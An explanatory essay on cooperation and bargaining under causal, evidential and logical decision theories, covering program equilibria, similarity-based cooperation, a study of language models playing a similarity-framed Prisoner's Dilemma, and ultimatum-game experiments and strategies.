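An unexploitable program can still do worse than other programs against some opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot earns 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot earns 2. No program does best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they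 found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program that excludes such opponents.

### What the theorems leave open

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the search for a proof could take impractically long. It would be unusual even for artificial agents to read each other's code, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, and people can't read each other this way.

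Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems also hold for programs with limited time, if one chooses the limits well. Critch and colleagues agree about FairBot, but are less sure that existing results in logic establish this for every program in the family.

The theorems also don't show that LDT is better than CDT. The programs carry out rules that a programmer chose, and the programmer is in an ordinary causal situation. Suppose a CDT programmer knows that her opponent has submitted FairBot. If she submits a program that defects against it, FairBot will read her code and defect, and she will earn at most 1. If she submits FairBot, this *causes* the other program to cooperate, and she earns 2. She has the same reason to submit FairBot as the CDT agent in the earlier example had to rewrite itself before a predictor read its code. The theorems give proponents of LDT a narrower result,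 which is that two separate procedures can each depend on what the other will do and still both reach an answer.

The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the programmers will reach. Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, since neither programmer gains by replacing her own program. In games with several ways to share the benefits of cooperation, programs modelled on FairBot still face a bargaining problem, which Barasz and colleagues leave unsolved.

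### Players who know only how similar they are

Real agents usually know something about each other, but much less than the full code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, assume that each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. In their main example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each programmer chooses only a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. This number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1.

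If both programmers choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so her program cooperates only if the noise is 0.8 or less, and it defects 20% of the time. The other program, whose threshold is still 1, now defects 10% of the time. In this game each defection adds 1 to the defector's own payoff and takes 3 from the other player. She gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, a net loss of 0.1. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, because the gap again makes the other program defect more often. So it is an equilibrium for both programmers to choose a threshold of 1.

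Oesterheld and colleagues prove that players who see only a single number measuring how different they are can sustain every cooperative outcome that players with full access to each other's code can. For any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff her opponent can force on her, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes favor one player. But in symmetric games like this one, if the measure treats both players alike, rates copies as most similar and meets one further condition, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

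They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks then reached a partly cooperative result in 26 of these runs, with an average payoff of about −2.77 over all 28. The networks learned to cooperate only after training that encouraged it, and they lost some of that cooperation as they adapted to each other.

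As with FairBot, the analysis concerns people who choose programs. By design, it does not address what an agent should do once it is already playing.

### Language models with a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested that question on language models. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0 and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was a certain percentage similar to the model's own. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten responses from each model at each step.

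When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores then affected the models very differently:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, complete from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
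| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest at a score of 80%, where it cooperates 70% of the time, then falls to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

Many of the models treated the score as the probability *s* that the other agent would make the same choice, and usually assumed the other agent would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 0.5. A few responses assumed instead that the other agent would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), and the cutoff rises to 0.75.

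Kundu and colleagues tested the first calculation by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, while keeping the payoff for defecting against a cooperator 1 point higher. This lowers the cutoff to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores, as the calculation predicts. GPT-5.4 mini still defected at every score. Even at a score of 100%, its written reasoning used the CDT argument that defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

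The models that cooperated mostly did so to earn more points for themselves. Another language model classified their reasoning and rarely found concern for the players' combined payoff. It found superrational arguments like Hofstadter's in up to 96% of responses, and more often as the score rose. But EDT and LDT can both recommend cooperating with a similar agent, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were following LDT. Many of their calculations used only the probability of a match, as EDT would.

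Kundu and colleagues also had five of the models play each other with similarity scores based on their actual answers to standard tests. Scores from tests of moral judgement and personality led to average payoffs of about 1.7, close to the maximum of 2 for mutual cooperation. Scores from a test of expert knowledge, on which the models' answers differed much more, led the models to defect almost every time, with an average payoff of 1.02.

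The models were not good at judging whether a score deserved any weight. In one condition, they were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated such scores as noise, and when the score was 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Wording also affected the models' choices. When the same information was given as a percentage difference, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. A high score gives an LDT agent a reason to cooperate only if it reflects a shared way of deciding, and most of these models' choices did not reliably depend on whether it did.

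## The ultimatum game: the textbook solution and how people play

In the ultimatum game, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player moves first. An experimenter gives two strangers $10 to divide. One of them, the Proposer, offers the other, the Responder, some whole number of dollars. The Responder sees the offer and accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. They play only once and never learn who the other person was.

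Arbital treats the game as a model of bargaining without competing offers. A seller values her used car at $5,000, and the only buyer in town values it at $8,000. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains add up to $3,000. If he refuses to pay more than $5,300, she can take a tenth of the combined gain or lose the sale, much like a Responder offered $1.

### Solving the game from the end

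Economists solve the game by *backward induction*. They work out what the player making the last choice would do, then use the answer to work out the choice before it. A Responder offered $1 can have $1 or nothing. If she cares only about money, she accepts, and she accepts any larger offer for the same reason. The Proposer can foresee this. Offering $1 leaves him $9, and any larger offer leaves him less, so he offers $1.

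Besides assuming that both players care only about how much money they get, this argument assumes that both are rational and that the Proposer knows the Responder is rational and selfish (Fehr and Schmidt 2001, *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*).

If the Proposer offers $0, the Responder gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects. Suppose she would accept with probability *q*. Offering $0 then earns the Proposer an average of 10*q* dollars, while offering $1 earns him $9, so he offers $0 if *q* is above 0.9 and $1 if it is below. The usual answer of $1 therefore assumes that the Responder has more than a 10% chance of rejecting $0.

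Now suppose that the Responder plans to reject anything below $5 and the Proposer offers $5. He would get nothing if he offered less, and he would keep less than $5 if he offered more. She can't gain by changing her plan for lower offers, since he isn't making one, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A plan to reject anything below $9, paired with an offer of $9, is also an equilibrium. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every possible split is the outcome of some equilibrium.

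The encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game* notes that the Responder need only reject unfair offers often enough to make fair ones at least as profitable for the Proposer. For example, if she accepts a $1 offer no more than five times in nine, he expects at most $5 from making it.

Subgame perfection, a requirement that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out all these plans. A Nash equilibrium requires the Responder's plan to be a best reply only to the offer that the Proposer actually makes. Subgame perfection requires it to be a best reply from every point of the game onward, including points that the players never reach. One such point follows an offer of $1, where accepting pays $1 and rejecting pays nothing, so the plan "reject anything below $5" fails the test. The Responder is equally selfish in both kinds of equilibrium, but subgame perfection also requires her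 to do as well as she can after *every* offer, taking that offer as fixed.

A dominance argument gives the same result. A plan to accept every positive offer does at least as well as a plan to reject low ones, whatever the Proposer offers, and it does better if the offer is low. But this comparison also holds the offer fixed while the plan varies, so it would be a poor guide for a Responder whose plan the Proposer could foresee.

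CDT gives the same advice once the Proposer has made his offer. Nothing the Responder does now can cause him to have offered more, so accepting $1 leaves her $1 richer than rejecting it. EDT gives the same advice as CDT, as it does for the transparent boxes, because she has already seen the offer.

According to Arbital, the economists' answer is derived from CDT, though most textbooks don't mention it. This is doubtful as history, since Selten's work came several years before philosophers formulated CDT. But the economists' answer and CDT share the key step of treating the offer as settled and comparing only what follows.

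The match holds for the Responder's reply but not for everything a CDT agent might do. If the Responder could commit to rejecting low offers and show the Proposer her commitment before he chose, CDT would give her a reason to do so. A CDT Proposer offers $1 only if he is confident that she will accept it, and he offers more if he expects her to refuse.

### The first experiments

Werner Güth became a professor of economics at Cologne in September 1977, and that month the organisers of a workshop he attended gave him 1,000 German marks for experiments. In earlier bargaining experiments people had usually talked face to face, so their looks or a previous acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted a simpler design. With two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, he ran the first ultimatum experiment and published it in 1982.

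Thousands of ultimatum experiments and extensions have followed. According to Güth and Kocher, Proposers most often offer half and on average offer 40% to 50%, and Responders almost always accept offers of that size. The encyclopedia article cites a 2004 analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues of 37 studies, in which the average offer was about 40%. In the original experiment, some participants reasoned backward from the end, but more often than not they failed to reach an agreement because the other player found the resulting offer unacceptable.

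The surveys disagree about how often people reject very low offers. Güth and Kocher write that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20% of the money. Fehr and Schmidt put the chance of rejection in that range at 40% to 60%, so about half of such offers would succeed.

Proposers may offer so much because they are generous or because they fear rejection. In the *dictator game*, the second player cannot reject the offer. Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 and found substantially higher offers in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection must explain part of what Proposers offer. It is hard to say how much, because small changes in the dictator game have large effects. Fehr and Schmidt mention one version in which everybody gave something and another in which almost 90% gave nothing.

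### What each offer is worth to the Proposer

Proponents of LDT often quote one set of acceptance rates for a $10 game. The figures come from the second of two studies by Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. They asked 306 psychology students at a Californian university to respond online to 20 offers, four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and told them that the offers came from earlier participants. Multiplying each acceptance rate by what the Proposer keeps gives his expected gain:

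| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responders accept | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | $6 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | $7 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | $8 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | $9 | 20% | $1.80 |

A Proposer who followed the textbook would earn $3 less on average than one who split the money evenly. Responders would have to accept a $1 offer more than 53% of the time for it to do as well as an even split. A purely selfish CDT Proposer who knew these rates would therefore offer $5, or perhaps $4 if he doubted the six-cent difference between the two. Real Proposers seem to choose about the right amount. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1991 experiment by Roth and colleagues in which the most common offer tended to be the one that maximised the Proposer's expected income.

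The acceptance rates for low offers seem less reliable because Calvillo and Burgeno's two studies differ. In the first, 184 students from the same pool each saw a single offer of $2 out of $10, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the second study. At that rate, a Proposer offering $2 would earn $4.34 on average, not much less than from an even split. Perhaps $2 looked worse to students in the second study because they had also seen offers of $4 and $5.

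Calvillo and Burgeno also caution that more than 80% of their participants were women, and that only a few, picked at random, received the money they had chosen, so the rest may have treated the offers as hypothetical. People reject hypothetical offers more often than real ones. Even so, De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in another sample in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*. Their participants accepted 98% of even splits, 45% of offers of three-tenths, 17% of two-tenths and 11% of one-tenth.

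### Stakes, culture and second thoughts

Rejecting $1 costs very little, and people reject offers less often as the stakes rise. The encyclopedia article cites experiments by Andersen and colleagues in which the rejection rate approached zero at very high stakes. This gives the textbook answer some support, though few everyday bargains involve months of income.

Offers also change when players pay for their roles. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, and participants paid about twice as much to be the Proposer as to be the Responder. Hardly anyone then split the money evenly. Offers clustered around a third of the money, roughly matching the ratio of the prices.

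People in different places also play differently. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States. About 90% of the farmers would reject an offer of a fifth of the money, while 63% of the students would accept it. In Papua New Guinea, Responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. They may have disliked an unequal outcome even in their own favour, or not wanted to owe somebody for a large gift. A 2007 experiment that Güth and Kocher mention suggests that chimpanzees play more like the textbook's selfish Responder than people do.

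A defender of the textbook answer could say that people reject low offers in anger and would accept if they thought about it, but the evidence for this is mixed. People reject more unfair offers under time pressure and fewer after a ten-minute delay. Calvillo and Burgeno also gave their students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball (5 cents, not 10). Students who did well on the puzzles accepted more offers, but puzzle scores explained only about 2% of the variation in responses. These students were also more likely to accept fair offers, so perhaps they simply understood the game better. However, when Knoch and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a brain region thought to restrain selfish impulses, people accepted *more* unfair offers, which suggests that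 rejecting them takes self-control.

None of these experiments directly tests CDT. CDT is a rule for pursuing whatever an agent values, and a Responder who would gladly pay $2 to punish a greedy stranger has a causal reason to reject an offer of $2. Güth and Kocher make a similar point about rationality in general. The results refute the assumption that people always maximise their own money, but they do not show what else people care about.

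### Inequality or intentions?

One explanation is that people dislike getting less than others. In a model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, a Responder subtracts some amount, α, for every dollar by which she is behind. If she accepts an offer of *y* dollars out of 10, and *y* is below 5, the Proposer has 10 − 2*y* dollars more than she does, so accepting is worth:

y − α(10 − 2y)

Rejecting is worth 0, since both players get nothing. She therefore accepts $1 only if α is at most 1/8, $2 only if it is at most 1/3, $3 only if it is at most 3/4, and $4 only if it is at most 2. Taken at face value, Calvillo and Burgeno's figures imply that about a fifth of their students had an α above 2, which means being a dollar behind bothered them more than losing $2. The model does not explain why students rejected 4% of even splits.

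It also implies that a Responder should not care what else the Proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this by changing the Proposer's alternatives while keeping the offer the same. Responders rejected $2 out of $10 more often when the Proposer could have offered half than when he could not have offered more. A dislike of inequality cannot explain the difference, because the Responder chose between the same two outcomes each time.

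The result fits better with *reciprocity*, the tendency to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. A Proposer who offers $2 when he could have offered $5 has treated the Responder badly. She has much less reason to punish him if $2 was the most he could offer.

Fehr and Schmidt describe another experiment by the same team, designed to separate the two motives. The Proposer could offer either $5 or $2 out of $10. Under the normal rules, Responders rejected 56% of the $2 offers. In a second version, a rejection took $2 from each player, leaving the Proposer with $6 and the Responder with nothing. Rejecting no longer narrowed the gap, which was $6 either way, yet Responders still rejected 19% of the $2 offers. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of the rejections came from a wish to punish. This estimate may be too low, because punishment was also less effective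 in the second version, where a Responder who gave up $2 took only $2 from the Proposer instead of $8.

Reciprocity cannot be the whole explanation either. In its pure form, it predicts that nobody will reject an offer that a computer picked at random, since there is no unkindness to punish. When Sally Blount tested this in 1995, Responders accepted substantially less from a computer than from a person, but they still rejected some offers. They were no more forgiving when a neutral third party had made the offer than when the Proposer had, which is odd if intentions are what matter. Fehr and Schmidt point out flaws in that experiment, including deception in one version. Later experiments with better controls also found that people punish a computer's choices less than a person's, but still punish some of them. Fehr and Schmidt think that both motives play a role and that revenge is stronger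 in some games.

Proposers seem to know that Responders care about their intentions. Inaba and colleagues (2018), in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, told Responders that some Proposers had chosen their own offers and others were passing on offers chosen by a computer. Proposers made more unfair offers when Responders couldn't tell who had chosen them.

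### Reputation and evolution

A Responder known to reject low offers should receive better ones, so rejecting $2 today could earn the Responder more later. This would be ordinary self-interest, and CDT would recommend it. But the experiments are anonymous and the players meet only once, so there is no reputation to gain. Reputation can explain the rejections only if people bring habits into the laboratory that serve them well outside it. In that case, it also correctly predicts the result of the experiment by Falk and colleagues, because a reputation for refusing $2 is useful only against people who can be pressed to offer more.

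Evolution could have produced the same habits without anybody calculating the benefits. Suppose that nearly all Responders accept anything, and a few tough ones reject offers below $4. Proposers recognise a tough Responder with probability *r* and offer her $4 when they do. They offer everyone else $1, including the tough Responders they fail to recognise. An easy-going Responder then earns $1 a game, while a tough one earns 4*r* dollars on average. The tough type does better and can spread if Proposers recognise it more than a quarter of the time. If Proposers could never tell the types apart, the tough type would earn nothing and die out.

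The evolutionary explanation's prediction for the experiment depends on what evolved. If people evolved a plain distaste for small shares, they should reject $2 equally often whatever the Proposer's alternatives were. If they evolved anger at people who could have offered more, they should reject $2 less often when the Proposer had no choice, as they did in the experiment. An evolutionary explanation can therefore fit either result, but the experiment supports only the second version. Proponents of LDT read the same result as a sign that people respond to what others could have predicted about them.

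## The ultimatum game under logical decision theory

A Responder's reply to a $1 offer determines whether she gets the dollar. If the Proposer can foresee that reply, it also affects whether he offers $1. An LDT Responder considers both effects, while a CDT Responder considers only the first, because the Proposer has already made his offer by the time she replies.

### A reply that also affects the offer

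Suppose the Proposer follows CDT, cares only about money and can predict exactly how the Responder will answer every offer. If the Responder's policy is to accept any offer of at least $1, he offers $1. If her policy is to reject anything below $5, he offers $5, because a lower offer would earn him nothing. An LDT Responder compares whole policies and prefers the second, since it earns her $5 instead of $1.

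Suppose that the Proposer offers $1. An updateless Responder rejects it, even though, taking the offer as given, she would get $1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting. She compares policies from the position she was in before she saw the offer, as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker did when she decided to pay. A policy of accepting $1 is worse from that position, because a Proposer who foresaw it would offer $1. A perfect predictor would never have made her this offer, so either the Proposer misjudged her or his offer did not depend on her policy. In the second case, LDT gives a different answer.

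Arbital's *Ultimatum game* explains that an EDT Responder accepts the dollar because she has already seen the offer, so her reply gives her no new evidence about it.

Her answer would change if she had to write down her minimum before opening a sealed offer. Writing "$5" would be evidence that a good predictor had offered at least $5, just as taking only the opaque box is evidence that it is full. A CDT Responder would still write "$1", because her note could not change an offer already in the envelope.

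### When each player knows the other's algorithm

Suppose that each player knows what algorithm the other runs and can work out what it will do, by simulating it or by proving things about it. The offers are then as follows:

| Proposer | Responder | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT | $1 |
| LDT | CDT or EDT | $1 |
| CDT or EDT | LDT | $9 |
| LDT | LDT | Nobody has derived one |

An LDT Proposer who chooses by searching for proofs first looks for a proof that some offer will earn him $10, and then for a proof that some offer will earn him $9. He cannot prove that a CDT Responder will accept $0, but he can prove that she will accept $1, so he offers $1, as a CDT Proposer would.

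An LDT Responder can run the same kind of search over her own policies. Against a CDT Proposer, she finds a proof that rejecting every offer below $9 will earn her $9. He simulates her reply to each offer from $1 to $9 and sees that she will accept only $9. He may think her irrational, but he has to treat her policy as fixed. He would rather have $1 than nothing, so he offers $9.

This works only if he is nearly certain what she will do. Arbital says that he needs to think it sufficiently likely that she follows LDT, and one can calculate how likely. Suppose he gives probability *s* to her rejecting everything below some minimum *m*, and otherwise expects her to accept $1. Offering *m* earns him 10 − *m*, while offering $1 earns him 9(1 − *s*) on average. He therefore offers *m* only if:

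s > (m − 1) / 9

The Proposer will give an LDT Responder $9 only if he is more than 89% sure that she will reject anything less. The threshold is 44% for $5 and 11% for $2. If she knows that he is 50% sure she will reject any offer below her demand, she should therefore ask for $5 rather than $9.

When both players follow LDT, telling them to do whatever they would have committed to in advance doesn't help. The Responder would have liked to commit to rejecting any offer below $9, and the Proposer to never offering more than $1. If both did so, neither would get anything, and neither has an obvious claim to have committed first.

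Searching for proofs may not help the Responder either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a proof-searching agent can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome. When the Proposer's offer depends on how he reasons about the Responder's demand, she may have no proof that demanding $9 will get her $9.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two exact copies can see that it is best for both to cooperate. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a forum post, tries to extend this reasoning to the ultimatum game. It argues that each player should commit to offering half and rejecting less, because each might have had either role and the other has probably made similar commitments. But if both instead commit to offering $1 of the $10 and accepting $1, a player with an even chance of either role averages ($9 + $1) / 2 = $5, the same as from an even split. The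 argument therefore gives even exact copies no reason to prefer one split to another if they care only about their average winnings.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT works equally well with one agent or several, but the ultimatum game between two LDT players is a gap in that claim, at least for now.

### Accepting low offers some of the time

Arbital reports an informal answer that Yudkowsky suggested in unpublished discussion. Suppose the Responder thinks $5 each is fair, perhaps because a standard formula called the Shapley value divides the money that way, but she isn't sure the Proposer agrees.

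If she rejected everything below $5, a Proposer who sincerely thought that $4.99 was fair would leave them both with nothing. If she accepted everything, a Proposer who could predict this would offer her less than $5. Yudkowsky's suggestion is that she should always accept $5 or more, and accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability:

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

She accepts $4, for example, with probability (5/6)^1.01, or about 83%. Multiplying the probability by what the Proposer keeps gives his average gain:

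(10 − q) × (5 / (10 − q))^1.01 = 5 × (5 / (10 − q))^0.01

For any offer below $5, the fraction 5/(10 − *q*) is less than 1, and raising it to the power 0.01 gives a number just below 1. The Proposer's average gain is therefore a little less than the $5 he could have had by offering half, and it shrinks as his offer gets lower.

| Offer | Responder accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain | Average lost to rejections |
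|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

(Arbital gives $4.98 and $3.32 for the $4 offer because it rounds the probability to 83%.)

The Proposer never gains on average from a low offer, but rejections waste money, and the Responder bears most of the loss. On average, compared with an even split, a $4 offer costs the Proposer one cent and the Responder $1.67. If they agree that $5 is fair, the Proposer offers $5 and neither loses anything. According to Arbital, some waste may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and remove the players' incentive to lie about what they want.

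The exponent need not be 1.01. As a commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* shows, an even split is the Proposer's best offer if the Responder accepts each lower offer *q* with any probability below 5/(10 − *q*). The closer she stays to that limit, the more she earns from Proposers who offer less than half. She can apply this rule by secretly drawing a minimum acceptable offer at random before she sees the Proposer's offer. With whole-dollar offers, the curve above amounts to drawing a minimum of $1 about 55% of the time, $5 about 17% of the time, and $2, $3 or $4 the rest of the time.

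But staying so close to the limit works only if the Proposer predicts her very accurately. If he thinks she accepts $4 offers 84% of the time, instead of 83.2%, he expects $5.04 from offering $4, which is more than the $5 he would get from an even split, so he offers $4. If she used an exponent of 2, she would accept $4 offers only 69% of the time, and he would have to overestimate that rate by 14 percentage points before a $4 offer tempted him. But she would earn an average of $2.78 instead of $3.33 when offered $4. A Responder whom others predict badly should therefore be stricter than Yudkowsky's formula suggests.

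A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that a flat refusal of anything below $5 gives a rational Proposer just as much reason to offer $5, and that the curve encourages optimists to try their luck. Both points are right, but the curve does better when a Proposer honestly disagrees about what is fair. If he would offer $4 under either rule, the Responder earns $3.33 on average with the curve and nothing with a flat refusal. If he would offer $5 under a flat refusal but gamble on $4 under the curve, the curve costs her $1.67 on average. She therefore does better with the curve unless Proposers who gamble outnumber those who honestly disagree by about two to one. The post also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that rejections are not meant as retaliation, since a low offer "could be an honest mistake".

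The same post describes an attempt to use the idea at work. A risk analyst told their employer that they would stay in the job with a probability of 100% after the highest performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a poor one and 50% after a formal warning. The analyst received an average rating and rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss did not see the roll. CDT could also recommend such an announcement, since it is an ordinary causal act, at least if the analyst could be relied on to carry it out. An LDT Responder may get the same benefit without announcing anything, but only from a Proposer who can predict her.

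The rule also applies to other bargains. In the used-car example, a price of $6,500 divides the $3,000 gain evenly. A seller who thought this price fair would refuse an offer of $5,300 about 45% of the time, since it would give her only a tenth of the gain.

Arbital also applies the idea to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no known end. In each round, both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. One player makes it clear that he will cooperate in only two rounds out of three, and will defect forever if the other player ever defects. If she always cooperates, he gets $7 every three rounds and she gets $4. Permanent defection would give each of them $3, so a CDT player accepts his plan. An LDT player who thinks $6 each is fair accepts it only 74% of the time and otherwise always defects. He then averages 0.74 × $7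 + 0.26 × $3 = $5.96, slightly less than the $6 he would get if both always cooperated.

### A Responder who demands $9

The Responder could use the same arithmetic to aim for $8 instead of $5. She would always accept $8 or more, and accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with a probability just below 2/(10 − *q*). The Proposer's best offer would then be $8, and a CDT Proposer who knew her rule would make it.

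An LDT Proposer does not want to reward such demands. Suppose he faces a Responder who accepts nothing below $9. *Ultimatum game* describes two options. He can offer $5, in which case neither gets anything, or he can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. Under the second option he averages 50 cents and she averages $4.50, which is less than the $5 she could have had by asking for half.

More generally, he can meet a demand for *d* dollars with a probability just below 5/*d*. He could safely agree to a demand for $9 up to 55% of the time, and to a demand for $6 about 83% of the time. With the $6 demand, she would average slightly less than $5 and he would average about $3.33. The averages are the same, but with the roles swapped, when a Proposer offers $4 to a Responder who thinks $5 is fair.

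His alternative offer needs to be as low as $1 because she might be bluffing. If he offered $9 half the time and $5 otherwise, and she accepted both, she would average $7 and gain from her demand. If the alternative is $1 and she accepts it, she averages $5 and gains nothing by bluffing.

This policy costs the LDT Proposer money when he meets a Responder who really won't accept less than $9. A CDT Proposer gives in and keeps $1, while the LDT Proposer keeps 50 cents on average. He accepts the loss because Responders who could predict that he would always give in would demand $9 every time.

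If both players follow these rules and think an even split is fair, neither can gain by claiming more than half. Claiming less does not help either, since a Responder who is content with $4 will probably get $4. Both players therefore have reason to make honest claims, provided they already have similar ideas of what is fair.

### Soft Responders

The Proposer often knows only what Responders are like on average. A few unusually forgiving Responders, whom Arbital calls "doves", can then make it profitable to make low offers to everyone.

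Suppose most Responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time. Offering $3 to one of them is worth 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, so it is better to offer $5. But soft Responders accept $3 offers 90% of the time, which makes the same offer worth $6.30. If a fraction *f* of Responders are soft and the Proposer cannot tell which, offering $3 earns him:

$4.90 × (1 − f) + $6.30 × f = $4.90 + $1.40 × f

This exceeds $5 when *f* is greater than 1/14. For example, if one Responder in ten is soft, the Proposer expects $5.04, so he offers $3 to everybody.

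The firmer Responders can restore the Proposer's incentive to offer $5 by rejecting $3 offers more often. If one Responder in ten is soft, the firmer ones must accept $3 less than about 69% of the time, and if half are soft, less than about 53% of the time. Once more than 79% are soft, the others cannot deter him even by rejecting every $3 offer. The soft Responders bear some of the loss from their leniency, but they also leave everyone else with lower offers or more rejections.

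### How people compare with the curve

People reject low offers much more often than they would if they followed Yudkowsky's curve. The table compares the curve with the acceptance rates from Calvillo and Burgeno's second study. The last column covers the higher-scoring students, who answered at least 5 of the 17 puzzles correctly. Its figures are approximate because Arbital read them off a graph.

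| Offer | Yudkowsky's curve | All students | High puzzle scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | 92% |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | 51% |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | 33% |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | 26% |

A Proposer who offered $3 instead of $5 would lose about 2 cents on average against the curve, and $1.65 against the students as a whole. The high scorers differ from the curve in another way, by accepting $4 offers so often that a Proposer would average $5.52 from offering $4 but only $4.95 from offering half. They therefore discourage offers of $3 but not of $4, while an LDT Responder who thought $5 was fair would discourage both.

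Arbital suggests that people may be following a different rule, which is to give the Proposer about as much, on average, as he tried to give them. A Responder who followed this rule exactly would accept an offer of *q* with probability *q*/(10 − *q*), which is 67% for $4, 43% for $3, 25% for $2 and 11% for $1. This fits the students' responses to $3 and $2 offers well, but they accepted $4 and $1 offers more often than the rule predicts. The participants in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* fit the rule for offers of three-tenths and one-tenth of the money, but accepted offers of two-tenths less often than it predicts. The rule describes people fairly well, but nobody has derived it from LDT.

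Arbital suggests that soft Responders might explain the extra harshness, because firm Responders have to make up for them. This can explain why some people are very strict, but not the averages. To make $5 the better offer, firm Responders need only bring the acceptance rate for $3 offers across all Responders below 71%. The students' average, which already includes any soft Responders, was 45%, far lower than necessary unless Proposers predict Responders' behavior so inaccurately that a large margin is needed.

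The LDT account fits the experiment by Falk and colleagues better. People in that experiment accepted $2 more readily when the Proposer could not have offered more. An LDT Responder would do the same, since no policy could get her more than $2. She could still discourage him from offering $1 by accepting it with a probability just below 8/9, which would make his expected payoff slightly less than the $8 he keeps by offering $2.

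But people who simply resent unkindness would also respond this way, so the experiment does not favour LDT over reciprocity. Random offers from a computer are a harder test for both explanations. A Responder's policy cannot affect a random draw, so an LDT Responder would accept any positive amount, but people still reject some of these offers.

People may also ask themselves what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. Economists call this universalization, and it resembles Hofstadter's superrationality. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) compares it with social preferences as an explanation for rejections. In its model, before learning her role, each player chooses an offer to make and a minimum to accept. Like the argument about copies, universalization alone doesn't favor an even split, because a policy of offering and accepting $1 also gives players an average of $5 if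 everyone follows it. Favoring the even split requires something else, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes.

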